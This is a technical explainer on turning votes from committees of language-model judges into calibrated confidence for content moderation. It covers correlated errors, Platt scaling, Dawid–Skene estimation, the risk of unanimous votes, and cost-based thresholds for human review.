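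A beta distribution that fits one committee well may not fit another. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, credit Kaniovski (2010) with the point that competence and pairwise correlation do not determine the joint distribution of votes. Committees that match on both can differ greatly in majority accuracy. Sasahara and colleagues likewise note that a positive correlation between pairs does not by itself determine how often a committee splits.

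An opinion leader, for example, produces a different pattern. Jury theorists often model dependence as the influence of one outside source on every voter, and *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates that influence into a correlation coefficient. In a simple version, the leader is right 70% of the time. Each voter copies the leader with probability 0.625 and otherwise answers independently, also with 70% accuracy. Two voters' errors then have a correlation of 0.625², or about 0.39.

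The next table compares this committee with three others that have the same competence and correlation. In the common-factor model, which Turkmen and colleagues use, a normally distributed influence shifts every voter's score.

| Vote | Beta-binomial | Common factor | Ising, same couplings | Opinion leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 6–3 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
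| 7–2 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 8–1 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| 9–0 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| All nine wrong | 4.0% of items | 4.3% | 4.7% | 1.9% |

The first three columns differ by at most five points, so the choice between these models matters little unless a posterior lies close to the threshold. With an opinion leader, a 6–3 majority is more likely to be wrong than right, because a narrow vote is a sign that the leader was wrong. When the leader is right, each voter is right 89% of the time, and narrow votes are rare. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right only 26% of the time, and three or four dissenters often vote for the correct label.

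More extreme patterns widen the range further. If the voters are always right on 48% of posts and right 43% of the time on the rest, a 9–0 vote has a posterior of 0.99. If they are always wrong on 14% of posts and right 82% of the time on the rest, the same vote has a posterior of 0.49. The chance that all nine are wrong is 0.3% in the first case and 14% in the second, although competence and correlation are the same in both.

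A platform can use labelled items to distinguish many of these patterns if it records the whole distribution of votes instead of only the average correlation. For example, among 1,000 labelled posts, the beta-binomial committee would be unanimously wrong on about 40 and the opinion leader's committee on about 19.

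## How is the conversion fitted and checked with data?

The platform can also estimate the posterior directly from labelled posts, without assuming a model of correlation. It runs the committee on a calibration set, a sample of posts whose correct labels it knows, and records how often the leading label was right at each vote count. If 7–2 majorities were right 67% of the time in that sample, the next 7–2 majority gets a confidence of 67%. Statisticians call this method histogram binning, with each vote count as one bin.

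The platform does not have to estimate competence or correlation, because both already affect the votes it counts. Nine exact copies of one voter would be right on about 70% of their 9–0 votes, while nine independent voters would be right on nearly all of theirs. In either case, the platform would get the correct figure from its counts without knowing which committee it had.

The counts also depend on how common each label is. Suppose the platform builds its calibration set from equal numbers of banned and allowed posts, but only one real post in a hundred breaks the rule. With a correlation of 0.39, a unanimous vote for a ban would be right 89% of the time in the calibration set but only about 7% of the time on real posts. The calibration set should therefore be a random sample of the posts that the committee will judge, with the same voters and prompts as in real use. If the voters judge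 one kind of post better than the other, the platform also needs separate rows for "banned" and "allowed", which raises the number of bins from five to ten.

Some bins receive few labels, which makes their accuracy estimates less precise. For Kohli's nine models, 290 of the 319 unanimous answers were correct, giving a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of about 87% to 94%. For the 145 answers with only five votes, the interval is about 39% to 55%.

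With a smaller calibration set, the platform may not be able to tell whether to accept a vote. Among 300 labelled posts, its correlated committee would produce about 48 votes of 7–2. If 67% of these were right, the interval would run from 54% to 81%, which includes the 75% threshold. The platform would need about 900 labelled posts to show that the accuracy of 7–2 votes is below the threshold. It would need nearly 30,000 for 8–1 votes, because their true accuracy is 76%, very close to the threshold.

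### Fitting a curve through the counts

A curve lets labels at one vote count inform the estimates at the others. Platt scaling, also called logistic scaling, uses a curve with two parameters, *A* and *B*. For an answer with margin *m*:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*A* + *Bm*)))

The log-odds that the answer is right are then *A* + *Bm*. The platform chooses the *A* and *B* that make the results in the calibration set most likely. Condorcet's formula with equal priors is the special case in which *A* is 0 and *B* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), or 0.85 for a competence of 0.7. For the beta-binomial committee with a correlation of 0.39, the best fit is about −0.27 for *A* and about 0.24 for *B*, so each vote of margin adds less than a third as much to the log-odds as it would if the votes were independent.

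The conversion can also use an input other than the margin. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two vote counts, after adding one to each count so that a unanimous vote does not give an infinite value. The next table shows how well each curve would fit the beta-binomial committee if the platform had unlimited labels. The curve for the log ratio has only one parameter, a slope of about 0.85.

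| Vote | True posterior | Curve using the margin | Curve using the log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 6–3 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 7–2 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 8–1 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 9–0 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The curves need far fewer labels than the separate counts, but they have small errors that more labels cannot remove. With 100 labelled posts, the estimate for a 7–2 vote has a standard error of about 12 points if the platform uses only the 7–2 votes, and about 5 points if it uses the margin curve. With 1,000 posts, the separate count is slightly better, because its standard error is below 4 points while the curve has a permanent error of 4 points.

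Isotonic regression assumes only that confidence never falls as the majority grows. It has no fixed formula and fits at most one value per vote count, merging neighbouring counts when the larger majority has the lower success rate. Suppose that, among 100 labelled posts, 8 of the 14 majorities of 5–4 were right (57%) and 8 of the 15 majorities of 6–3 were right (53%). The method would merge the two groups and give both a confidence of 16/29, or 55%. If the success rates at 7–2, 8–1 and 9–0 were already in rising order, it would leave them unchanged.

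Isotonic regression and a small table of counts can both produce extreme values. If all 36 unanimous votes in a sample were right, either method would give the next unanimous vote a confidence of 100%.

The assumption that the curve rises can be wrong. In the earlier example, the committee was always wrong on 14% of posts and right 82% of the time on the rest. Its posterior was 0.999 after a 7–2 vote but 0.49 after a 9–0 vote. No rising curve can fit both values, so the platform should look at the raw counts before smoothing them.

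### Using the full distribution of votes

Dadkhahi and colleagues apply their log ratio to a task in which a language model compares two texts several times, voting each time for the first text, the second text or a tie. Their method uses all three counts, whereas a majority vote ignores the number of ties unless ties win.

They calculate two numbers from the votes. The number *s* is half the log ratio described above, and *t* is the logarithm of (ties + 1)/(all votes + 1), which rises with the share of ties. The probabilities that the first text is better, that the second is better and that they are tied are then proportional to

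e^(*βs*), e^(−*βs*) and e^(*η*₀ + *γt*)

The calibration set determines the three parameters. *β* sets how much the balance between the texts matters, *η*₀ sets how common true ties are, and *γ* sets how strongly votes for a tie count as evidence of a true tie. If ties are impossible, only *β* remains and the model becomes the log-ratio curve in the table.

The fitted method was more accurate than majority voting on each of two translation tasks and six tasks from RewardBench 2, a test of how well models judge responses. With 12 votes from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gain ranged from about 5 to 14 points. It was largest on factual accuracy, where 53% of the pairs were true ties but majority voting produced ties on only about 6%. On Chinese-to-English translation, where 18% of pairs were true ties, majority voting produced too many, at about 49%, and the fitted method produced about 33%.

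Much of the benefit probably came from learning how often to declare a tie. Dadkhahi and colleagues report accuracy and average error but not whether the fitted probabilities were calibrated, so their results do not show that a platform could compare those probabilities with a threshold.

The method needed few labels. Its error fell sharply as the calibration set grew from 20 examples to 60–80, and hardly changed beyond 100. But parameters fitted on the translation tasks usually worked poorly on RewardBench 2, and vice versa. Even a new prompt can change the votes. Across three wordings of the same request, Gemini's share of tie votes on one set of translations ranged from 12% to 38%, so a platform that rewrites its prompt should refit its conversion.

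### Adding the voters' identities and the topic

The vote count leaves out who voted for what. The platform can keep this information by giving each voter a separate weight:

log-odds of a ban = *A* + *B*₁*x*₁ + … + *B*₉*x*₉

Here *x*ⱼ is 1 if voter *j* votes for a ban and −1 otherwise. This is logistic regression. Because it fits all ten parameters together, it can allow for some shared errors. If two voters always vote alike, their weights add up to the weight one of them would get alone, whereas weights calculated from each voter's accuracy alone would count the same opinion twice. Nine voters can produce 512 patterns of votes, too many for a table. Logistic regression has only ten parameters, but fitting them still takes more labels than fitting the two in Platt scaling.

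Chandler, Surve and Su (2024), in *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)*, used differently worded prompts as the voters. Each prompt asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 whether a summary contained factual errors, and 16 methods, including logistic regression, combined the yes-or-no answers. Applying Platt scaling to the combined scores greatly reduced the calibration error and changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Such a small change in accuracy is expected because Platt scaling keeps the scores in the same order.

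Topics can differ in difficulty and in how common each label is. The simplest way to account for these differences is to give each topic its own value of *A* and share the other parameters. A separate curve for each topic is more flexible but needs labels from every topic.

Labels from other topics may be poor substitutes for labels from the topic itself. Hovsepian, Liu and Murugesan (2024), in *Label with Confidence*, calibrated the confidence scores of a Llama 2 model on 12 product-classification tasks. The average calibration error was 7.0 points before calibration and 6.8 after the best calibration using only labels from other tasks. Labels from the task itself reduced it to 6.3 points with 20 examples, 4.4 with 50 and 3.8 with 100. The calibrated figures are somewhat optimistic because each is the best result from several methods. They also come from one model's internal scores, so a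 committee's votes might need a different number of labels.

### Checking the result

The platform should check its conversion on labelled posts not used for fitting, since a flexible curve can fit chance patterns in one sample. One check is a reliability table with a row for each vote count.

The Brier score summarises the errors in one number. For each answer, take the confidence minus 1 if the answer was right, or minus 0 if it was wrong, and square the difference. The score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Three ways of giving confidence to the beta-binomial committee's answers would have these scores:

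| Confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Condorcet's formula for independent voters | 0.227 |
| 74% for every answer | 0.194 |
| The true posterior for each vote count | 0.176 |

Condorcet's formula ranks the answers correctly, but it is so overconfident that it scores worse than giving every answer the same figure, 74%. That constant is calibrated, but it scores worse than the true posteriors because it does not separate a 5–4 vote from a 9–0 vote. The constant and the true posteriors would both have an expected calibration error of zero.

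Even with a low Brier score and a good reliability table, the confidences can be wrong for some kinds of post. For example, the committee described earlier guesses on the hard half of the posts. A confidence of 78% for its 7–2 majorities would pass the check and clear the platform's threshold, but on hard posts those majorities are right only half the time. If the hard posts share a recognisable feature, such as language or subject, separate reliability tables for each group would reveal the problem.

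Ecologists found large differences of this kind among human voters. On Snapshot Serengeti, a website where volunteers identify animals in photographs, an average of 27 people classified each image, and the project used the most common answer. Swanson, Kosmala and colleagues (2016), in *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data*, compared these combined answers with expert identifications for 3,829 randomly chosen images. The combined answers were right on 97.9% of the images, while individual experts, measured against the same final identifications, were right on 96.6%.

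Accuracy varied widely by species. The volunteers' answer of "giraffe" was always right, but "jackal" was right 70% of the time and "aardwolf" 50%. For some rare species, accuracy stayed low even with 30 volunteers per image.

A random sample contains few rare animals, so Swanson and colleagues added images that the volunteers had labelled as rare species, for a total of 5,558. These extra images show how often the label "aardwolf" is right, but not how many aardwolves the volunteers missed, because the missed ones were labelled as other animals. Similarly, if a platform added extra posts labelled "banned" to its calibration set, they would not show how many rule-breaking posts its committee had allowed.

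Disagreement among the volunteers was a good guide to which images needed an expert. Swanson and colleagues measured it with an index called evenness, which is 0 when everyone names the same species and 1 when the votes are spread equally over all the species named. The answer was right on 99.8% of images with an evenness below 0.5, but on only 85% of those above it. For studies of rare animals, they recommend that experts review every image above 0.5 that volunteers labelled as the target species or a similar-looking one. Reviewing the images labelled as similar-looking species catches target animals that the volunteers missed.

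The accuracy of such votes also differs between projects. *Camera settings and biome influence the accuracy of citizen science approaches* (2020) reports 97.9% for Snapshot Serengeti but 93.5% for AmazonCam Tambopata, which used the same kind of vote. A reliability table from one project may therefore be wrong for another.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labels cost money, and the Dawid–Skene method of 1979 does without them. It begins with a guess about each voter's accuracy and then alternates between two steps:

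1. Treat the current accuracies as true and calculate the posterior for each item.
2. Treat those posteriors as true and recalculate each voter's accuracy as the average probability that the voter's answers were right.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. The full method estimates how often each voter gives each answer for each true label, but a version with one accuracy per voter shows how it works.

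Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo label 100 posts. They all agree on 60. Cleo disagrees with the other two on 30, Ana on 5 and Ben on 5. If each starts with an estimated accuracy of 70%, the first step gives a unanimous label a posterior of 0.93 and a 2–1 majority a posterior of 0.70. The second step then raises the estimated accuracy to 82% for Ana and Ben and 72% for Cleo. In the next round, Ana's and Ben's labels have more weight, so the posts on which they outvote Cleo lower her estimate further. The estimates settle at about 95% for Ana and Ben and 67% for Cleo.

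These estimates are correct if the three err independently. But the same votes could arise if Ana and Ben shared a misconception. Suppose they were both wrong on 25 of the 30 posts where Cleo disagreed with them, the unanimous labels were all right, and Ana and Ben were each wrong whenever they were the only one to disagree. Ana and Ben would then be right on 70% of the posts and Cleo on 95%. The method would rate the wrong people as more accurate, and only correct labels or outside knowledge could reveal the mistake.

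In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) adapted the Dawid–Skene method to language models. They tested a committee of nine models, each with at most three billion parameters, on 1,560 questions in science, law, everyday reasoning and school mathematics. Their version estimates one reliability per model and uses how often each model gave each answer across eight samples, instead of only its top choice.

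| Method | Needs labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No | 63.0% |
| Average of the models' answer distributions | No | 71.4% |
| Best single model | Yes, to identify it | 75.0% |
| Weights estimated from labels | Yes | 76.2% |
| Weights estimated from agreement | No | 76.9% |

Keeping the answer distributions improved on majority voting by 8.4 points, and using the estimated weights added another 5.5. Their small lead over weights fitted with labels could be due to chance. Most of the improvement over the best single model came from the 120 mathematics problems, where that model was weak and others were stronger.

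The confidences were much too high, averaging 99.1% when only 76.9% of the answers were right. The calibration error was 22.3 points. Part of the cause is that the method counted a model's eight samples as eight separate pieces of evidence. When Rozza and colleagues counted them as one, the average confidence was still 91.7% and the calibration error 15.5 points. The models also chose the same wrong answer more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Adding a term for shared errors did not help and slightly lowered accuracy.

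Rozza and colleagues conclude that the scores need recalibration before anyone uses them as probabilities. A platform could estimate the weights from unlabelled posts and then fit a Platt curve to the weighted scores, using a small labelled calibration set only for the curve's two parameters.

Estimates from agreement can also fail completely. When Rozza and colleagues gave the method only one answer per model, it had a second solution that fitted the votes better but was right on only about 9% of questions. The usual starting values avoided this solution, but a lower starting value led to it every time. With only three models and each model's eight samples counted as one piece of evidence, the method failed in 58 of 84 committees. In most of those cases, its answers rarely matched the most common answer, which is a warning sign that can be checked without labels.

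### How wrong the estimated error rates can be

The total error rates that Zhang and Martinez estimated from unlabelled votes were usually too low. They also checked their estimates of the false acceptance rate (the chance that a model accepts a wrong answer) against human labels for the same 42 combinations of model, prompt and test set.

The binomial model, the version that assumes independent judgments, should produce 95% intervals that contain the true rate about 95% of the time. None of its 42 intervals for false acceptance contained the rate from the human labels.

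The beta-binomial model did better. Its intervals contained the human-label rate in 90% of cases on the test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and in 57% on the harder set. Most of the failures on the harder set came from cases where a model accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. The method assumes that models accept right answers more often, so it cannot detect these cases without labels.

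The beta-binomial intervals had better coverage but were much wider. On the balanced test set, those for false acceptance averaged 53 percentage points in width, about twelve times the width of the binomial ones. A random sample of about 14 wrong answers, each judged once, would give an interval about as wide as the beta-binomial one. A platform can therefore learn more about false acceptance from even a small set of labels than from hundreds of unlabelled votes.

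The beta-binomial model still underestimated the total error rate in many cases, and simulations with a true rate of 0.25 suggest that very strong correlation was one reason. With ten judgments per item and a correlation of 0.5, the binomial estimate was too low by 0.087 on average and the beta-binomial estimate by only 0.016. At a correlation of 0.9, the shortfalls were 0.217 and 0.187. When nearly all the judgments of an item are the same, ten provide little more information than one. Zhang and Martinez also show that estimating the correlation without labels requires at least five judgments per item in most cases.

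How useful the votes were depended mainly on how much more often a model accepted right answers than wrong ones. When this gap was above 80 percentage points, right answers got a higher posterior than wrong ones 96% of the time. When it was below 20 points, the posteriors separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A platform can estimate the gap from a small labelled sample before relying on unlabelled votes.

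Labels did not improve the ranking of individual items, even when they improved the estimated share of right answers. Where the gap was positive, revealing the true label for 10% of items cut the average error in that share from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points, but the chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one fell from 81% to 75%. This was partly because a few labels sometimes caused the method to reverse the ranking. If right and wrong answers receive nearly the same votes, labels on other items cannot separate them, so the platform needs better voters.

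## When is a unanimous vote a warning?

When nine voters agree, they may all be right or they may all have made the same mistake. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed that if one rare fault can mislead every voter at once, adding more votes that agree can make the answer less likely to be right.

Suppose that on 99% of posts, the platform's nine voters are each right 70% of the time and err independently. The other 1% contain slang that every voter misreads, so all nine give the wrong label. Among 10,000 posts, the slang causes 100 unanimous mistakes. On the remaining 9,900, the voters are unanimously right about 400 times and unanimously wrong about 0.2 times. A unanimous label is therefore right in about 400 cases out of 500, or 80%.

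For *n* unanimous voters with competence *p* and a fault on a fraction *f* of posts, the formula is:

posterior = (1 − *f*)*p*ⁿ / [(1 − *f*)*p*ⁿ + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *f*]

With *p* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.01, the posterior is 0.90 for three voters, 0.93 for five, 0.80 for nine and 0.32 for fifteen. The early votes help because they rule out accidental mistakes. With five voters, accidents produce a unanimous mistake on 0.24% of posts, while the fault produces one on 1%. Each further voter breaks the unanimity on 30% of the posts that everyone had got right, but on none of the faulty ones.

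A single dissenter rules out this fault, so the posterior for an 8–1 vote stays at 0.997. With ten voters, the posterior for a unanimous vote would fall to 0.74, just below the platform's threshold, while the posterior for a 9–1 vote would be well above it.

### Faults that favour one answer

In Gunn and colleagues' own examples, the fault pushes every result towards one answer, whether or not that answer is true. They imagine testing a Roman pot for a trace element that suggests it came from Britain. Each test has a 30% error rate, and British and Italian origins are equally likely. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the element, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. The probability of a British origin peaks at about 95% after five positive tests. With further positive tests it falls towards 50%, because contamination becomes the more likely explanation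 and half of the contaminated pots are British.

If the contaminated tests still carried a little information about origin, the probability would fall and later rise back towards 100% as the weak evidence accumulated.

On the platform, a badly worded prompt could have a similar effect by making every voter choose "banned" on 1% of posts. If half of all posts broke the rule, a unanimous ban from nine voters would be right 83% of the time, while a unanimous "allowed" would be right 99.95% of the time. If only one post in a hundred broke the rule, a unanimous ban would be right just 5% of the time, compared with 95% without the fault. The difference between the two labels is another reason to keep a separate reliability table for each.

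Gunn and colleagues also apply the argument to police line-ups. They assume, based on an earlier experiment, that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. If 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt, the probability of guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%.

Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule in the Talmud under which the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant whom all its judges voted to convict. In a court of 23, conviction required between 13 and 22 votes. They conclude that a system with such faults needs an upper threshold as well as a lower one, so that it does not accept suspiciously one-sided votes. They acknowledge that real judges talk to one another, so their exact curves for the court are unlikely to be right.

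A fault can limit confidence even when more agreement never lowers it. One common test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 repetitions should reduce the risk to at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But Gunn and colleagues estimate a chance of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ that a memory error breaks the testing program within a month, and repeating the test with the broken program cannot reduce that risk.

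### Gelman's objection

The statistician Andrew Gelman responded in a blog post, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*. He found it hard to believe that, as more witnesses agreed, their agreement could become no better than a guess. He suspected that the result depended heavily on an independence assumption, and pointed out that the paper contained no data from real line-ups.

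The independence assumption does cause the fall. In Gunn and colleagues' model, fifteen witnesses would all recognise a guilty suspect in an unbiased line-up only about once in 18,000 cases, so almost any unanimous identification by that many witnesses must come from a biased line-up. But some culprits are easy to recognise. A reader of Gelman's blog gives the example of two suspects, one blond and one black-haired. A hundred witnesses might agree because they all saw blond hair, and their agreement would be good evidence.

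The same objection applies to the platform. Suppose one-fifth of the posts without the fault are so obvious that every voter is right, and voters are right 62.5% of the time on the rest. Their average competence on all posts without the fault is still 70%. The table compares this case with independent voters and with the beta-binomial committee, whose error correlation is 0.39 before the fault is added. All three columns include the 1% fault that makes everyone wrong.

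| Unanimous voters | Independent otherwise | One-fifth of posts obvious | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 100 | Almost 0 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

With obvious posts, the posterior levels off instead of collapsing. In the beta-binomial committee, it rises up to about 45 voters and then falls very slowly. Gelman's suspicion was therefore justified, but Gunn and colleagues are right that a rare fault can keep confidence well below certainty.

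The posterior odds that a unanimous vote is right equal the number of items the committee gets unanimously right divided by the number it gets unanimously wrong. Adding voters lowers these odds only if the first number shrinks by a larger proportion than the second. In a very large committee, the odds depend on how many items every voter gets right and how many every voter gets wrong. With a 1% fault, obvious posts need to make up only slightly more than 3% of the total to keep the posterior probability above 75%.

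Kohli's nine models were unanimously right about ten times as often as they were unanimously wrong, so an upper threshold on agreement would have sent that panel's most reliable answers to a human. A platform can check its own ratio by labeling a few randomly chosen posts that received unanimous votes. If unanimous votes were right only 80% of the time, the chance that 20 chosen at random were all right would be about 1%.

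### Unanimous approval of computer code

*Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tests a rule that accepts a database query only if every judge approves it. Six language models wrote queries for 82 tasks, and committees of one to six of the same models judged the 492 queries. Ullah and Serwadda checked whether each query was correct by running it on ten databases and comparing its results with those of a human-written query.

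The best pairs of judges approved nearly all the correct queries, but also up to about 60% of the incorrect ones. At 60%, unanimous approval would multiply the odds that a query is correct by only about 1.7. Committees of four or five approved far fewer incorrect queries, but also fewer correct ones.

Ullah and Serwadda rank committees by the approval rate for correct queries minus the rate for incorrect ones, but this difference does not determine the posterior. A committee that approves 90% of correct queries and 50% of incorrect ones has the same difference as one that approves 50% and 10%, but unanimous approval multiplies the odds that a query is correct by 1.8 for the first committee and by 5 for the second. Most of the six models answered nearly all the tasks correctly, so the test probably contained few incorrect queries, which makes the false approval rates uncertain.

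The value of agreement also depends on the task. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement between independently trained models can select answers to reasoning problems better than process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. It identifies low correlation between the models' errors as the decisive condition. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) studied truthfulness where answers can't easily be checked. On five benchmarks, polling models was not consistently more accurate than taking a single answer, even at 25 times the cost.

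### How discussion changes the vote

Discussion can produce unanimity even when the voters disagreed widely at first. Huang and colleagues measured the effect of discussion by running the same agents with and without communication. They made 20 agents by combining four open-weight language models with five prompting styles, and tested them on five sets of questions.

In a debate, every agent saw the others' answers once and could revise its own. In a chain, each agent saw all the earlier answers. In a tree, agents above the bottom layer saw the answers of the two directly below them. In a hub, only one agent saw the others' answers. The correlations below are regression estimates for two agents with different underlying models and prompting styles.

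| Arrangement | Error correlation | Calibration error of the vote share (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.35 | 18.0 |
| Hub | 0.37 | 17.6 |
| Tree | 0.42 | 14.8 |
| Debate | 0.47 | 14.6 |
| Chain | 0.53 | 19.5 |

If the correlation among nine voters rose from 0.35 to 0.53, the effective number of independent voters would fall from about 2.4 to 1.7. Yet the vote share was better calibrated after a debate than without communication, probably because the separate agents' vote shares had often been too low and discussion raised them. Where the vote share was already too high, more agreement would make its calibration worse. The chain's calibration error also varied greatly between sets of questions.

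Accuracy alone would not have shown how much the votes changed. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions about common misconceptions, 32% of the initially correct agents became wrong after communicating in a chain, while 9% of the initially wrong agents became correct. Average accuracy still rose by 0.6 points, because only about 22% of the answers had been right before the agents communicated.

Huang and colleagues also found that sharing an underlying model raised the correlation by about ten points, while sharing a prompting style raised it by less than one. The estimate for shared models deserves caution because, in the same regression, this factor reportedly explains 0.00% of the variation, which is hard to reconcile with so large an effect.

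### Revising an answer after seeing the others

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) examined revisions one at a time. Four small open-weight models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, 62.9% of initially correct answers became wrong. When all six gave the correct answer, 51.5% of initially wrong answers became correct.

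Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. Their baseline was a mixed group in which three peers were right and the other three each chose a different wrong answer. Compared with that baseline, unanimous wrong peers raised harmful revisions by 47 points, while unanimous correct peers raised helpful revisions by only 19.

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the mixed group already favoured the correct answer. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, followed unanimous peers almost regardless of whether they were right. It abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers when the peers were wrong and corrected 98.2% of its mistakes when they were right. Qu and colleagues note that the initially wrong answers were probably on harder questions, and that the peers gave no reasons.

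A vote may add little once the voter has seen the others. Suppose the platform's ninth voter, with a competence of 0.7, sees eight unanimous votes. Suppose also that it revises at the rates Qu and colleagues found when it disagrees with them, and never changes its answer when it already agrees. If the eight are right, the ninth agrees with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.515, or about 0.85. If they are wrong, it agrees with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.629, or about 0.74. Its agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the eight are right by only 1.15, compared with 2.33 for an independent vote.

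To block harmful revisions and keep the helpful ones, the platform would need to know which original answers were right, because a revision can be harmful only if the original answer was right. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) tested whether signals such as a model's stated confidence or internal activations could identify these answers. Across six model families, the best signals had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89, well short of perfect separation.

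Hu also simulated groups of models that revised their answers after seeing how the others had voted. On TruthfulQA, depending on the run, groups reached the correct consensus 71–100% of the time when most agents started with the right answer, but only 0–32% of the time when most started with a wrong one. Increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 did not help, and hiding the agents' confidence from one another made no difference. The simulations were small, used mostly models from the same family, and let agents exchange votes but not arguments, so they do not show what a debate over evidence would achieve.

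### Votes taken before discussion

A platform can preserve some of the lost information by recording each vote before discussion. Suppose independent voters split 5–4 and then confer until they all agree with the majority. If they only saw one another's votes, the discussion added no evidence, and the posterior for the answer should still be 0.70. If someone pointed out a relevant fact, the posterior may be higher.

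The platform could measure how much the discussion adds by fitting a logistic curve to labelled posts, with the vote margins before and after discussion as the two inputs. If the margin after discussion gets almost no weight, the platform should rely mainly on the vote before discussion.

Huang and colleagues tested a more elaborate method that represents the agents as a network, with links for who saw whose answer and how often two agents were right or wrong together on similar questions. A trained model compares this network with one from a run without communication and estimates the probability that the group's answer is correct. The method's average calibration error was 5.6 points and its AUROC was 83.6%, compared with 8.2 points and 72.8% for Platt scaling of the vote share. Its calibration error was 6.6 points and its AUROC was 82.2% on communication patterns absent from its training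 data.

Adding the run without communication accounted for only a small part of the gain, raising the AUROC from 81.3% to 81.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The network after discussion already contained most of the information, including the agents' identities and their past correlations. A platform that has only the final count lacks this information, so recording the earlier votes might help it more.

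### The surprisingly popular answer

Another approach is to ask voters to predict how others will vote. The "surprisingly popular" rule, which *Machine Truth Serum* (2019) credits to Prelec and colleagues, then picks the answer that got more votes than the voters predicted, even if most of them voted against it.

Suppose a post contains an insult that only three of the nine voters recognise. These three vote "banned" but expect 70% of voters to miss the insult and choose "allowed". The other six vote "allowed" and expect 90% to agree. On average, the voters predict 83% support for "allowed", but it gets only 67%. "Banned" gets 33% instead of the predicted 17%, so the rule selects it. The rule works here because the voters who recognise the insult also know that others tend to miss it.

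The rule cannot overturn a unanimous vote. If everyone chooses "allowed", that answer's actual support is 100%, and its predicted support cannot be higher. The rule can correct a mistake only if at least one voter recognises it and votes against it.

Shuo Liu tested this rule and several related ones on language models in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* (ICML 2026). Four models judged 871 code-review items, and every rule was about one percentage point less accurate than a simple majority vote. A smaller test on 150 general questions showed the same pattern.

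The difference was statistically significant but may involve very few items. Liu reports a p-value of 0.0078 for the surprisingly popular rule. An exact test gives that value when two methods differ on eight items and the same method is right on all eight. Eight items out of 871 would also match the reported gap of about one point.

The rules reduced the expected calibration error by 21–32% compared with majority voting. Shuo Liu suggests that they moderate extreme confidences, which helps calibration but slightly reduces accuracy. Platt scaling may improve calibration as much without asking for predictions, but it needs labelled examples.

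Shuo Liu also withdrew a claim that the team of models outperformed its best individual reviewer. The models' performance on the hardest items was already saturated, so testing the claim requires a harder benchmark. The paper attributes the rules' poor accuracy partly to the models' shared training data and partly to their stated confidences, which are sampled text and need not form consistent probabilities.

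## Where does the threshold fall when mistakes and reviews have a price?

So far the platform has used a threshold of 75% without any reason for that figure. The right threshold depends on what mistakes and reviews cost. Let *L* be the cost of acting on a wrong label, *r* the cost of a review and *e* the reviewer's error rate. If the leading label has posterior *π*, accepting it costs (1 − *π*)*L* on average. Escalating costs *r* for the review plus *eL* for the reviewer's own mistakes. Accepting is at least as cheap when

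*π* ≥ 1 − *r*/*L* − *e*

In other words, a review is worth paying for only if the reviewer's chance of being right exceeds the committee's by more than *r*/*L*.

Suppose a wrong label costs $100, a review costs $5 and reviewers are wrong 3% of the time. Escalating a post then costs $8 on average, including reviewers' mistakes, and the threshold is 0.92. The table gives the average cost of accepting each vote, using the posteriors calculated earlier for nine voters with a competence of 0.7.

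| Vote | Cost of accepting, independent errors | Cost of accepting, correlation 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | $30.00 | $46.70 |
| 6–3 | $7.30 | $40.00 |
| 7–2 | $1.40 | $32.70 |
| 8–1 | $0.30 | $23.90 |
| 9–0 | $0.05 | $11.10 |

If the voters err independently, the platform should accept the committee's label whenever the vote is 6–3 or stronger. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, it should send every post to reviewers, whatever the vote, because accepting even a unanimous label costs $11.10 on average and a review costs $8.

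A platform that used the column of independent posteriors for the correlated committee would expect to pay about $2.50 per post but would actually pay about $21.

If a review costs $15 instead of $5, the threshold falls to 82% and the correlated committee's unanimous labels pass. Accepting those labels and reviewing the rest costs about $15.50 per post, compared with $18 for reviewing everything and $26 for accepting everything. The original threshold of 75% would be right if a review cost $22.

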